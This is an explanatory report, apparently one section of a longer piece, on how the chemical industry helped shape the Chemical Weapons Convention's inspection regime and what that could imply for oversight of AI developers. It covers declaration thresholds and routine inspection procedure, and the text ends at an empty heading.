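# The chemical industry's partnership with the OPCW, Responsible Care, and what they imply for AI firms

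## The treaty, its inspectorate and the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Governments negotiated it in Geneva over about two decades, began signing it in January 1993 and brought it into force on 29 April 1997. It now has 193 member states. The four countries outside it are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan (Rozei, 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international agency in The Hague, runs the treaty, and its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites. Earlier arms control treaties had mostly limited the weapons that armies deployed and seldom affected private companies.

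Germany brought chlorine gas to the battlefield in 1915. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a background paper for the US Congress, the two sides used 17 toxic agents over the next three years. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but it left states free to make and store them, and the major powers did. Germany developed nerve agents such as sarin before and during the Second World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union built up vast stocks during the Cold War. Talks on a complete ban began in the early 1970s and moved slowly until the Cold War waned and Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale in its war with Iran.

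### Dual-use chemicals and the need to visit plants

Chemical weapons require a much smaller, less specialised and less costly industrial base than nuclear weapons. A state can make the agents with commercial equipment that almost any country can buy, and nearly all of the ingredients also go into everyday products such as pesticides, medicines, plastics and paints. Chemicals that have ordinary commercial uses but can also be used to make weapons are called dual-use chemicals.

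Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, and a single chemical step turns it into mustard agent, which severely damages the skin, eyes and lungs. An ink factory and a weapons plant would hold the same liquid and differ only in what they do with it.

A chemical weapons ban is very hard to check from a distance. Reconnaissance satellites can pick out missile silos and launchers, but a plant that makes a warfare agent may look from above just like one that makes pesticide. It may even be the same plant, running a different batch through the same equipment. The useful evidence is indoors, in the production records, pipework and tanks. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore considered it essential that inspectors be able to enter any of tens of thousands of chemical plants around the world. It judged that instruments installed inside plants might be open to tampering,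 and that they could make inspections less intrusive but could not replace them.

Governments also wanted visits because they did not trust one another. In 1984 George Bush, then US Vice President, told the negotiators that no sensible government enters a treaty unless it can verify "that it is getting what it contracted for". Some analysts also worried that a company might make warfare agents for a foreign buyer without its own government knowing, which governments' word alone would not reveal.

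### What the Convention bans

Members of the Convention may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. The hard part is defining a chemical weapon. A simple list of banned substances would have to leave out most dual-use chemicals, because industry needs them, and a state could get around it by inventing a poison that wasn't listed.

The negotiators defined the weapon by its purpose instead. Under Article II of the treaty, which the OPCW publishes in full, all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as chemical weapons, unless two things are true. The holder must intend them for a purpose that the Convention permits, and the types and quantities must fit that purpose. Lawyers and diplomats call this rule the general-purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are:

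- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical, whatever its origin, that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes.

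The condition about quantities matters a great deal in practice because an inspector can measure a firm's stock but cannot see its intentions. A firm with enough thiodiglycol for a year of ink-making has an obvious explanation, but one with fifty times that amount and no customers for it does not, whatever its managers say about their plans. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this test the principle of consistency.

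The Convention has three lists of chemicals, known as Schedules. They help determine which plants must report their activities and receive inspectors, but the ban also covers chemicals that are not listed. Heydenrych, in *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*, gives the example of chlorine, which is on none of the lists. Industry can make and sell it freely, but anyone who releases it to poison people is using a chemical weapon.

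The Convention also sets the same rules for every member, so a chemical company in the United States has the same reporting and inspection duties as one in a country that never owned a chemical weapon. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, puts different duties on states with nuclear weapons and states without them. It does not require the United States, as a nuclear-weapon state, to open its civilian nuclear sites to inspectors, although the United States has volunteered to do so.

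Members have now destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. The United States was the last to finish, on 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky, and the OPCW (2023) put the worldwide total at 72,304 tonnes. But Syria did not declare all its weapons. It joined the Convention in 2013, and by the following year the OPCW had verified the destruction of its declared stock. President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons, as Koblentz (2026) recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security*. Assad fell in December 2024, and the OPCW sent a team to Syria in May 2026. Its inspectors found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type that struck the Damascus suburb of Ghouta in 2013, UN Geneva (2026) reported. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era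 Chemical Weapons* (2026).

Syria is the clearest reason not to read too much into the 2023 milestone. The OPCW is good at confirming that a state has destroyed the weapons it declared. It is much less able to find weapons that a determined government hides, and the full extent of Syria's program became known only after the government fell. Koblentz adds that the United States has since halted its funding for finding and destroying such weapons.

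### The OPCW and the National Authorities

The OPCW is small for the size of its job. Its member states approved spending of about 82.9 million euros for 2026, of which some 33.2 million is for verification. The same decision (OPCW, 2025) provides for 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, and calls on 32 member states to pay overdue contributions. The world has tens of thousands of chemical plants, so most will not be inspected in any given year.

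The Technical Secretariat, a staff of international civil servants, compiles the data that states send in and carries out the inspections. The member states make the political decisions. Heydenrych stresses that the OPCW is not an enforcement agency. It can investigate a suspected use of chemical weapons at the request of member states and present its findings to them, but it cannot arrest or prosecute anyone. The OPCW received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013.

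The treaty binds governments, not companies, so each member has to pass laws that turn its treaty obligations into legal duties for firms on its territory. Each must also have a National Authority, the office that collects information from firms and deals with the OPCW. Each country decides what form this office takes. It may be one or two people inside a ministry if the country has little chemical industry, or a separate agency if it has a large one.

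Britain's national authority, which is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, illustrates how routine the work has become. It deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). British law obliges companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to give the authority the information it requests and to let OPCW inspectors in. The inspectors made five visits in 2025, three to producers of organic chemicals and two to facilities at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory. All five ended without incident or unresolved issues.

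### The industry and its associations

When governments concluded the Convention, the United States had roughly 20,000 chemical manufacturing plants and about a third of the world's production capacity. The Office of Technology Assessment put the industry's 1991 shipments at $292.3 billion and its workforce at 846,400. The industry was also one of the country's strongest exporters, with a trade surplus of about $16 billion in 1992, when US trade in goods as a whole ran a deficit of $96.3 billion. Rules that slowed the industry down or exposed its secrets would have hurt the US economy.

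The chemical industry is too varied worldwide for a single measure of how it has changed, but British declarations show some of the change in one country. In 1997, 132 British organisations declared that they made organic chemicals outside the three Schedules in reportable quantities. By 2025 the number had halved to 66. These figures count organisations rather than tonnes, so they do not show whether output fell, or by how much.

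Chemical firms mostly deal with governments through trade associations. The main one in the United States was the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), later renamed the American Chemistry Council (ACC). In 1993 its 180 member companies owned more than 90 percent of American production capacity, so its positions were very nearly those of the whole industry. Its European counterpart was Cefic, then the Council of European Chemical Industry Federations. Both took part in the industry's talks with the treaty's negotiators. The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) brings together national associations from around the world and has a joint steering committee with the OPCW.

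The associations also run Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme on safety, health and the environment, which added security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some associations make it a condition of membership. It is separate from the Convention, and OPCW inspectors do not check whether a firm follows it, but the industry tends to present the two together. The ICCA calls support for the Convention "a natural extension" of Responsible Care, and describes the industry as both a subject of verification and a partner and resource for governments and the OPCW. The ICCA is a trade body writing about its own members, so its statements are better evidence of how the industry wants to be seen than of how firms behave.

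### An unlikely agreement

It seems odd at first that chemical companies accepted inspections, because foreign arms inspectors were almost unheard of in American factories before the Convention. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had let Soviet teams into two American plants, but defence contractors operated both. The Convention extended inspections to companies that had no connection with weapons, and the multinational teams might include people from countries with competing chemical industries.

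The Office of Technology Assessment reported that companies' main concern about inspections was losing trade secrets, and that they expected compliance to cost more than officials assumed. The office thought that firms could protect themselves with careful preparation, and that inspections might add only marginally to the industrial espionage they already faced, but it was the firms that bore the risk. Part of the American industry had previously opposed chemical disarmament and successfully lobbied against Senate ratification of the Geneva Protocol, but by 1993 the major US chemical companies supported a far more demanding treaty.

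People who work on AI policy now ask whether frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could be brought to accept something similar. AI is also dual-use, and it already overlaps directly with chemistry. Heydenrych reports on an October 2024 conference in Rabat about AI and the Convention, where the main message from the chemistry sessions concerned openly available AI tools that work out how to make a given molecule. Such tools could let people with little training produce chemicals that until now only professionals could make. Even with this shared danger, whether AI companies will agree to inspection depends on why the chemical companies agreed and whether AI developers have the same reasons.

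## How the industry helped to write the inspection rules

American chemical companies at first opposed a ban on chemical weapons. Part of the industry made poison gas during the First World War, and afterwards the industry lobbied the Senate to reject the Geneva Protocol. American diplomats had proposed the protocol, but the Senate did not approve it until 1974, and the United States ratified it in 1975, half a century after it was signed.

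In the Vietnam War, American forces used napalm, an incendiary, and Agent Orange, a herbicide that strips the leaves from forests. Neither was a poison gas, but the public outcry extended to the firms that made them. The Office of Technology Assessment found that this outcry convinced manufacturers that military work could seriously damage their image. From then on, large American chemical companies tried to avoid any association with chemical warfare.

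### Early studies and plant visits

Scientists had meanwhile begun to study how an outsider could tell that a chemical plant was not making weapons. From 1970 to 1972, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) hosted experts from both sides of the Cold War who studied "phosphorus accountancy", according to *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2012). Nerve agents such as sarin contain phosphorus, so in principle an inspector could add up the phosphorus that a country's plants take in, subtract what leaves in pesticides and other products, and ask about the difference. But the ordinary losses and measuring errors of a big industry can be larger than the amount a weapons programme would need.

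The Pugwash movement, an international network of scientists who work on disarmament, began holding workshops on chemical disarmament in 1974. Participants visited chemical plants in West Germany, the United States and Sweden in the late 1970s, and in the Netherlands, East Germany and elsewhere in the 1980s. Trapp, who later worked at the OPCW as a senior planning officer, credits Pugwash with giving negotiators an informal place to discuss matters not yet ready for formal talks. It also brought chemists from companies and universities into the discussion. In 1991, SIPRI and Pugwash published a joint study on how to verify the uses of thiodiglycol, the dual-use solvent in pen ink.

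The CMA began to support a global ban on chemical weapons in 1978. By then its members no longer made them, and they preferred helping to shape a treaty to having one imposed on them. For some years this support required very little of the companies, because the talks were slow and the Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors.

Inspection of private chemical plants became a real prospect in the mid-1980s. The United States proposed strict inspections in 1984, and the Federation of American Scientists reported in December 1987 that the Soviet Union had unexpectedly accepted all the major provisions. The United States had made some of the proposals because it was confident the Soviets would refuse them, and these were now causing intense debate among American military and intelligence officials.

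The CMA's board adopted a policy in October 1987 that committed the association to work for the treaty. It also set up a Chemical Weapons Work Group of senior executives from ten major companies, who met US officials regularly to discuss the issues still open in Geneva. Will Carpenter of Monsanto, then one of the largest American chemical companies, chaired the group.

### Trial inspections

How much an inspector needs to see is hard to settle on paper, so governments and companies held trial inspections, in which a team tried out draft procedures in a working plant. In June 1986 Australia submitted a paper on one such trial in the chemical industry to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where governments negotiated the treaty, according to the document archive CBW Events. By 1990 the conference's papers also included a report from Egypt on its trial and one from France on its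 second.

American companies offered their own plants. In its board minutes for September 1988, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (1988) recorded that Carpenter's group was working on a trial inspection of several American facilities and might need several more to test the procedures. The group had been cooperating with sister associations in Canada, Japan and Europe, and had briefed the campaign staffs of both candidates in that year's presidential election, George Bush and Michael Dukakis. Carpenter told the board that progress was slow but that a treaty was possible within four years. He was right almost to the month, since the negotiators finished in September 1992. (The board adopted Responsible Care at the same meeting.)

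The CMA also tried out the draft forms on which plants would report their activities, and the US Commerce Department revised its versions after companies commented on them. Fred Webber, the CMA's president in the 1990s, later said that the association had put the inspection and record-keeping procedures through "live-fire tests over and over again". He did not say which tests led to which clauses of the treaty.

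The clearest evidence of what trials revealed comes from the US government's mock inspections. Ray McGuire, a chemist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote up the results, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the record of a hearing, reproduces a long extract. In one exercise, a team collected soil and water within a few metres of buildings that made rocket propellant, but took no samples inside. The team could not work out exact formulas, but its analysis identified the general type of propellant and some of the key ingredients of classified mixtures.

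Many of the techniques in that exercise would not have been part of a Convention inspection. But McGuire also described two exercises at ordinary chemical plants that used much simpler methods. At one, inspectors could detect a batch of a chemical at least three weeks after production had ended. At the other, they identified the product and some details of how the plant made it, again from soil and water outside the buildings. They used a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, an instrument that separates a sample into its components and identifies them, and that Convention inspectors would also carry. Inspectors could therefore learn a company's secrets without entering its buildings.

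Kathleen Bailey, a senior fellow at the same laboratory who opposed the treaty, acknowledged that the negotiators knew about this problem and wrote two limits into the rules. Inspectors may look only for a fixed "library" of relevant compounds, so that their instruments do not report everything else in a sample. They must also analyse samples at the site unless on-site analysis cannot settle a question.

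Entry to buildings caused a similar dispute, above all for challenge inspections, the short-notice visits that one state can request when it suspects another. Cooper (1990), a technical adviser to the British delegation, recalled in *Inspections on Request* that negotiators had first conceived of these visits as dramatic measures of last resort. Their scope, the subject of his article, was among the most difficult matters left in the talks. One remedy was random selective access, in which inspectors choose a certain number of buildings or rooms to enter. The host can therefore keep much of a site closed but cannot decide which parts. The final treaty includes this among the methods a sensitive site may use.

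### The Canberra conference

In the late 1980s, the world's chemical producers still disagreed about inspections. Negotiators in Geneva were stuck on two technical problems: how to separate chemicals relevant to weapons from those that industry legitimately uses, and how to design a workable system of checks. In September 1989, Australia held a conference, chaired by its foreign minister, Gareth Evans, which Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40* describes as an attempt to break this impasse.

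The Government-Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons met in Canberra from 18 to 22 September. About 400 delegates came from 65 to 70 countries (sources differ), and the company delegates represented about 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity. Chemical manufacturers and diplomats from the Geneva talks had never met on this scale before.

On the Wednesday, the manufacturers announced a joint statement that expressed "unequivocal abhorrence of chemical warfare" and called for a treaty to destroy all existing stockpiles and the factories that made them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. Trade associations from the United States, Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia pledged to work with governments towards a global ban. Tom Reynolds, who led the Australian industry delegation, said the world's chemical industry had never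 before issued a joint statement on anything.

The associations had negotiated behind the scenes for months beforehand. The last obstacle was getting the consent of Third World countries, which feared a ban would hold back their economic development.

The signatories promised only to support a treaty whose inspection rules were unfinished, and the statement placed no duty on any company. The parties included Iran and Iraq, which were accused of using chemical weapons on each other, and European industries with links to Libya's recent attempts to make them. Libya and Syria boycotted the conference, but they bought most of the ingredients they needed from foreign producers, so a commitment from those producers still had some practical value.

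The statement was more important for the talks. The Los Angeles Times identified the confidentiality of industrial secrets as a key issue in Geneva, and governments could no longer assume that their own chemical companies would fight an inspection system. At the end of that week, US Secretary of State James Baker and Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze met in Wyoming and signed a memorandum on exchanging data and trying out verification between their two countries, according to an Australian government statement in the PM Transcripts archive.

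### The industry forum in Geneva

After Canberra, the associations set up a forum that met regularly in Geneva and advised the negotiators. Its members were the CMA, Cefic, and the national associations of Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. All of them came from rich countries, which matters for what they later proposed.

The Office of Technology Assessment credited the forum with several provisions that limit how intrusive inspections can be and protect companies' confidential information. Industry experts helped in particular to shape the procedures for commercial plants. The finished treaty's protections include advance notice, time limits on visits, and the option of a facility agreement, which is negotiated for a particular site and sets out where inspectors may go and what they may look at. Carpenter thought the industry's main service had been "to bring the diplomats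 to reality" about what a technically sound treaty required.

Carpenter and Webber were both describing their own achievements, so their accounts may give the companies too much credit. American negotiators often cited the need to protect business secrets, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged that military and intelligence secrets were a much greater problem in the talks, especially for challenge inspections. Some of the rules that now protect chemical firms would probably exist even if no firm had asked for them.

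Moss (2001) goes further in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, a doctoral thesis on the negotiations. Moss argues that political change inside the Soviet Union critically influenced the outcome, more than the wish for compromise that nearly all the delegations shared. The two accounts are compatible. Without the thaw between the superpowers there might have been no treaty for the companies to improve, but that leaves open how much the industry affected its content.

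### The proposal of June 1991

In their June 1991 proposal, the companies asked for more inspections than governments were planning, which is the best evidence that they did more than defend themselves. Governments had planned to concentrate routine inspections on plants that produced dual-use chemicals of particular concern. The CMA and its foreign counterparts urged the negotiators to cover every plant capable of making warfare agents or their ingredients, whatever it actually made, and to randomly select which ones to inspect.

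The industry volunteered more of its own plants for inspection because the plants that made the dual-use chemicals were mostly in Western countries. A system limited to those plants would have sent inspectors repeatedly to American, European and Japanese factories and rarely to their competitors elsewhere. If every capable plant went into one pool, any given plant would be unlikely to be inspected, and the burden would be spread more fairly between countries.

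The proposal also closed a gap in the treaty. A government that wanted to make nerve agent in secret had good reason to avoid plants already on the inspectors' list and use an ordinary factory with suitable equipment. Random visits to any capable plant would make that riskier. The proposal therefore served both the companies' commercial interest and the treaty's purpose, but the companies would accept such broad coverage only if the inspection procedures let them protect their legitimate business interests.

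The United States at first favoured the idea. Then officials realised that some highly sensitive American military facilities produced or stored chemicals that the treaty would control. Under a broad definition, international inspectors could have visited these sites routinely, without suspecting a violation. American negotiators therefore narrowed the definition of the plants that routine inspections would cover. They did this to protect the government's secrets, although the chemical companies had been willing to accept the broader definition.

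Some developing countries also wanted narrower coverage, because they expected inspections to hurt their young chemical industries. Their unease predated the proposal. Ahmad Kamal (1989), Pakistan's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, had written that many developing countries abhorred weapons of mass destruction but felt that the talks did not fully reflect their concerns. A random system would move some of the burden from Western plants to theirs, so they disliked the feature that the CMA considered fair.

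The negotiators expanded routine inspection considerably, to include large producers of organic chemicals that appear on none of the treaty's lists, but they did not go as far as the industry had asked. The working group on verification was still discussing the chemical industry between September 1991 and January 1992, according to a report to the Conference on Disarmament (1992). In March 1992 Evans presented a complete Australian draft of the treaty to speed up the talks, and in June the chairman of the negotiating committee circulated a compromise package that included a chapter on the chemical industry. Governments settled the text that September.

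### The Senate debate of 1997

The United States signed the Convention in January 1993, but ratification required a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which had still not voted four years later. Moss explains that Hungary's ratification, the 65th, had started a 180-day countdown to entry into force. The treaty would take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States had joined.

Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called the treaty "dangerously flawed". On 15 April he held a hearing on its consequences for American business. Of the eight witnesses, only Webber and William Reinsch, an under secretary of commerce, spoke in favour of the treaty.

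He brought a letter of support signed by members of his board, including executives of Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and Exxon Chemical. He said the CMA had begun with many of the same worries as the treaty's critics and had spent close to 20 years working with Republican and Democratic administrations to resolve them. Its top priority had been to protect confidential information, and it believed the treaty's text did so. He argued that the United States had already stopped making chemical weapons and tightly controlled exports of their ingredients, so the treaty would mainly oblige other countries to do the same.

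Opponents answered that Webber spoke for big business. Helms pointed out that the CMA had 191 member companies, while by his figures the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses and perhaps 8,000. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who had told the committee a week earlier that large companies cope well with regulation and that it can even protect them from smaller rivals. Steve Forbes, the magazine publisher, made the same argument. Webber replied that a third of the CMA's members had sales below $100 million, although a company of that size is small only by the chemical industry's standards.

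The two sides disagreed widely about costs. Kevin Kearns, whose United States Business and Industrial Council represented about 1,000 mostly family-owned firms, estimated that an inspection would cost $10,000 to $500,000. Reinsch said that about 2,000 sites would have to file reports, and that for over 90 percent of them the report was a three-page form with mostly boxes to tick. Kearns did not dispute that the form was short, but said that a firm facing a fine of up to $50,000 for a mistake would first spend many hours finding out whether the rules applied to it.

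Several of the businesses that complained would have had little to do with the treaty's routine rules. Wayne Spears, who had built a plastic pipe-fitting company with 1,100 employees, said uncertainty about the treaty was delaying an expansion that would create a couple of hundred jobs. After Spears had left, Senator Joseph Biden, the committee's leading Democrat and a supporter of the treaty, said inspectors would have no reason to visit him. The oil refiner Ultramar Diamond Shamrock wrote that compliance might cost it $500,000 a year, and listed chemicals it expected to report, including chlorine, ammonia and sulphuric acid. None of these is on the Schedules, and the treaty's rules exempted oil refining. Sterling Chemicals' president signed a letter of concern, but another Sterling executive, Virgil Waggoner, had just signed the CMA's letter of support.

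Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees, had a much better case. Dixie made none of the listed chemicals, but it would have to report its output of other organic chemicals, which opened it to inspection. He did not find the paperwork unduly burdensome, and guessed that an inspection might cost up to $50,000. He worried instead that someone watching one of his reactors would learn its temperature, pressure, catalyst, ingredients and reaction time.

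Johnson explained why this mattered more to Dixie than to the largest companies. Makers of bulk chemicals such as ethylene run large plants around the clock, using technology that anyone can license or read about. They compete on scale, location and the cost of raw materials, so an inspector can learn little that would hurt them. A specialty producer makes small batches of many products on shared equipment, and its methods are the core of its business. Some of the companies with the most influence on the inspection rules therefore had less to lose from inspections than specialty producers did.

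Biden told Johnson that in his place he would have the same worry. Reinsch said that Dixie would face no inspection for at least the first three years, and that afterwards the Commerce Department would help the company draw up an agreement to keep inspectors away from what it needed to hide. Biden added that there would be only about 20 such inspections a year among a couple of thousand sites, so Dixie's chance of being inspected was not much better than in a lottery. These answers meant that Dixie faced much less risk, but they did not show that an inspection would be harmless.

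Bailey's testimony concerned challenge inspections, which can reach any site, including those of companies that make no chemicals. She drew on the Livermore mock inspections to argue that spying under cover of the treaty would be easy and almost impossible to detect. An inspector could wipe a surface with a handkerchief or draw air into a device that looked like a ballpoint pen. The official equipment might also reveal secrets, because traces of a sample remained after cleaning. To be safe, a company would have to buy the contaminated parts, at about $15,000 per inspection.

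Reinsch answered that in a challenge inspection, officials would work with the company to plan the inspectors' access and keep them away from its secrets, a practice known as managed access. Bailey replied that the samples in the propellant exercise had come from outside the building. Webber then listed the treaty's protections, including personal liability for inspectors who disclose secrets, and Bailey objected that Webber was describing routine inspections. None of those protections would stop someone from learning a secret from soil outside the fence. Reinsch expected few challenge inspections, however, and Senator John Kerry maintained that they would mostly concern military sites.

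Bailey also warned against reading too much into other industries' silence. She had told a biotechnology firm near San Francisco that inspectors could visit it under the challenge rules. Its lawyer thought this impossible because the firm made no chemicals. After she explained, the lawyer said that the Constitution protected the firm.

The inspections also raised a constitutional problem. The Fourth Amendment protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and a criminal search warrant requires probable cause, meaning some evidence of wrongdoing. A state can request a challenge inspection without such evidence. Forbes and Bailey argued that if a company refused entry, the government would either violate the company's rights or turn the inspectors away, and other countries would follow the example. Reinsch promised that officials would always obtain a warrant when a company refused, which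 met the constitutional objection but left open where the evidence would come from.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the treaty would work. Forbes said that anyone could make chemical weapons in a basement or a bathtub, so no inspection system could enforce a ban, and a treaty would only give Americans a false sense of security. Kerry agreed that no such treaty could be foolproof, but he replied that the United States was giving up its own chemical weapons anyway, so the choice was between having some means of tracing dangerous chemicals abroad and having none.

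Trade gave the companies a more immediate reason to want ratification. The Convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined it, and the United States had insisted on these restrictions under Reagan and Bush. If the Senate rejected the treaty, America's allies would have to apply the penalties to American exporters. Forbes said money from selling such chemicals to countries like Iran and China would be "blood money". Kerry pointed out that American firms did not sell to those countries, and Webber called the suggestion very unfortunate. He said his industry had long supported the country's export controls and took offence at the idea that it backed the treaty to supply dangerous governments.

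The Senate approved the Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. The treaty took effect five days later, with the United States as a member.

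## What chemical plants declare and what inspectors see

After the Convention took effect, most chemical companies encountered it as a form to fill in. Each year, a company sends its National Authority a declaration of what it has made, used or traded. The National Authority sends the figures to the OPCW, which inspects some of the sites to check them. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (the Verification Annex) sets out the detailed rules for declarations and inspections.

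### The Schedules and their thresholds

The three Schedules rank chemicals by how dangerous they are as weapons and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no commercial use, such as sarin, VX, mustard and the toxins ricin and saxitoxin. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry makes in modest quantities, including thiodiglycol, a solvent used in pen ink. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

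Many other plants make organic chemicals that are on none of the lists. The treaty calls a site that makes enough of them an "other chemical production facility", or OCPF. These sites must file declarations because they may be capable of making warfare agents or their ingredients, according to the American rules in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. The threshold is lower for plants whose products contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because nerve agents and mustard contain these elements.

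| | Must declare above (per year) | Open to routine inspection above (per year) | Minimum notice | Longest visit | Most visits to one site per year | Extent of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research or medical work; any amount for protective work | Every declared facility | 24 hours | No fixed limit | No fixed limit; depends on risk | The whole declared facility, with monitoring instruments if needed |
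| Schedule 2 | 1 tonne for most; 100 kg or 1 kg for the three most toxic entries | 10 tonnes for most; 1 tonne or 10 kg for the three most toxic entries | 48 hours | 96 hours | 2 | The declared plant and its records; other areas under a facility agreement or managed access |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 2 | The declared plant; other areas and records by agreement |
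| OCPF | 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 2 | The declared plants, under managed access; other areas and records by agreement |

Inspectors and the host country can agree to extend a visit beyond its time limit. The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to companies that make, process or consume a chemical. For Schedule 3, only producers declare their sites.

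The inspection terms in the table closely match the chemical risk. A Schedule 2 plant gets two days' notice and may have inspectors on site for four days, while an OCPF gets five days' notice and a one-day visit. OCPFs are the most numerous sites, and the OPCW knows least about them.

### A worked example

Suppose a site makes 150 tonnes of triethanolamine and 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, each in its own plant. Triethanolamine, an ingredient of cosmetics and cement additives that can also be used to make a type of mustard agent, is on Schedule 3. Thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2.

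The company must declare both chemicals, because its 150 tonnes of triethanolamine are above the 30-tonne threshold and its 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol are above the 1-tonne threshold. For thiodiglycol, the declaration identifies the plant and gives its capacity, the amount it made, the purposes of production and the amount the company expects to make the following year. For triethanolamine, the company only has to choose a range, in this case 30 to 200 tonnes, so a reader in The Hague could not tell whether the site made 40 tonnes or 150.

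Only the thiodiglycol plant is open to routine inspection, since its 12 tonnes exceed the 10-tonne threshold, while the 150 tonnes of triethanolamine are below the 200-tonne threshold. According to the *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, such a site receives a first inspection within a year of its first declaration. The OPCW then decides how often to return, up to twice a year, based on the risk that the chemical and the plant present. Inspectors who come for the thiodiglycol can also ask to see the triethanolamine plant if they need to clear something up.

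If the site produced 201 tonnes of triethanolamine, it would also enter the pool for Schedule 3 inspections. If its thiodiglycol production fell to 8 tonnes, the plant would stay open to inspection for a while, because the Schedule 2 rules take into account each of the previous three calendar years. A company therefore can't avoid inspection by cutting output for one year. An ink maker that bought more than a tonne of the thiodiglycol would have to declare it too, but a cosmetics firm that bought the triethanolamine would not.

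Each country's National Authority also adds up the country's production, imports and exports of Schedule 2 chemicals and lists the trade by partner country. The OPCW can compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a shipment that left in December and arrived in January, but it gives officials a reason to ask questions.

### How the OPCW selects sites

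The OPCW inspects declared Schedule 1 facilities regularly and chooses Schedule 2 sites by risk. For Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, a computer picks at random, with weights that spread inspections fairly around the world and take account of what the OPCW knows about each site. Because of the randomness, a company can't predict when it will be inspected.

The treaty also limits how many of these lottery inspections a country can receive in a year to three plus 5 percent of its declared Schedule 3 and OCPF sites, with a maximum of 20. A country with 20 sites can therefore receive at most four inspections, or one for every five sites. Countries with 340 or more sites reach the maximum, so a country with 1,000 sites can receive at most one inspection for every 50 sites.

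The ceiling protects countries with large industries from too many inspections, which is why Senator Biden could tell Dixie Chemical in 1997 that its chance of a visit was tiny. But it also makes a plant's chance of inspection lowest in the countries with the most plants, where a secret batch would be easiest to hide. The final rules therefore only partly achieve the even spread of inspections that the chemical companies proposed in 1991.

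### A routine inspection from notice to report

Inspectors check that the declaration is accurate and that the site's activities are consistent with the treaty, according to a UK government guide for companies (2016). They also check that the site isn't making any Schedule 1 chemicals. The thiodiglycol plant in the example above shows how a visit would go.

The OPCW notifies the National Authority at least 48 hours before its team reaches the plant. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells its officers to acknowledge the message within an hour. The National Authority then warns the company and sends officials to escort the team. Countries can object to individual inspectors only when the OPCW circulates its list of staff, well before any particular visit.

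The team lands at an agreed airport, where officials may check that its equipment is on the approved list. At the plant, managers brief the team for no more than three hours on the site, its work and its safety rules. The time limit prevents a company from using up the visit with presentations. The team and its hosts then agree on an inspection plan.

Inspectors mostly follow the chemical through the plant. They look at the tanks that hold the raw materials, the pipes that feed the reactors, the outside of the reactors, the storage area for the finished product and the waste handling. Thiodiglycol becomes mustard agent when it reacts with a source of chlorine, so an inspector would want to know whether the site has equipment and materials for that step, and what it uses them for.

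Inspectors also go through the records. If the company made 12 tonnes, sold 9 and has 2 in its tanks, it has to explain the remaining tonne. Losses in processing, a batch that failed a quality test or a late invoice might account for it. The inspectors can interview staff with company representatives present, and can ask the company to take photographs or samples. They don't usually ask for samples. The OPCW planned sampling and analysis for six of its 200 inspections in 2025.

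At the end, the team goes over its preliminary findings with the company and the officials, who can clear up misunderstandings. The head of the team signs the written findings, and a representative of the host country countersigns them, within 24 hours of the end of the inspection. The inspectors have ten days to write a final report, which contains only facts relevant to compliance. The host country can attach comments, and the report and any comments must reach the OPCW's Director-General within 30 days of the visit. The report stays confidential, so competitors and the public don't learn what the inspectors found.

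An OCPF inspection is much lighter. The company has five days to prepare, and the team has one day on site. The inspectors can see records only if the host country agrees that this would help, and it can manage their access even to the plants they came to inspect.

### How a company protects its secrets

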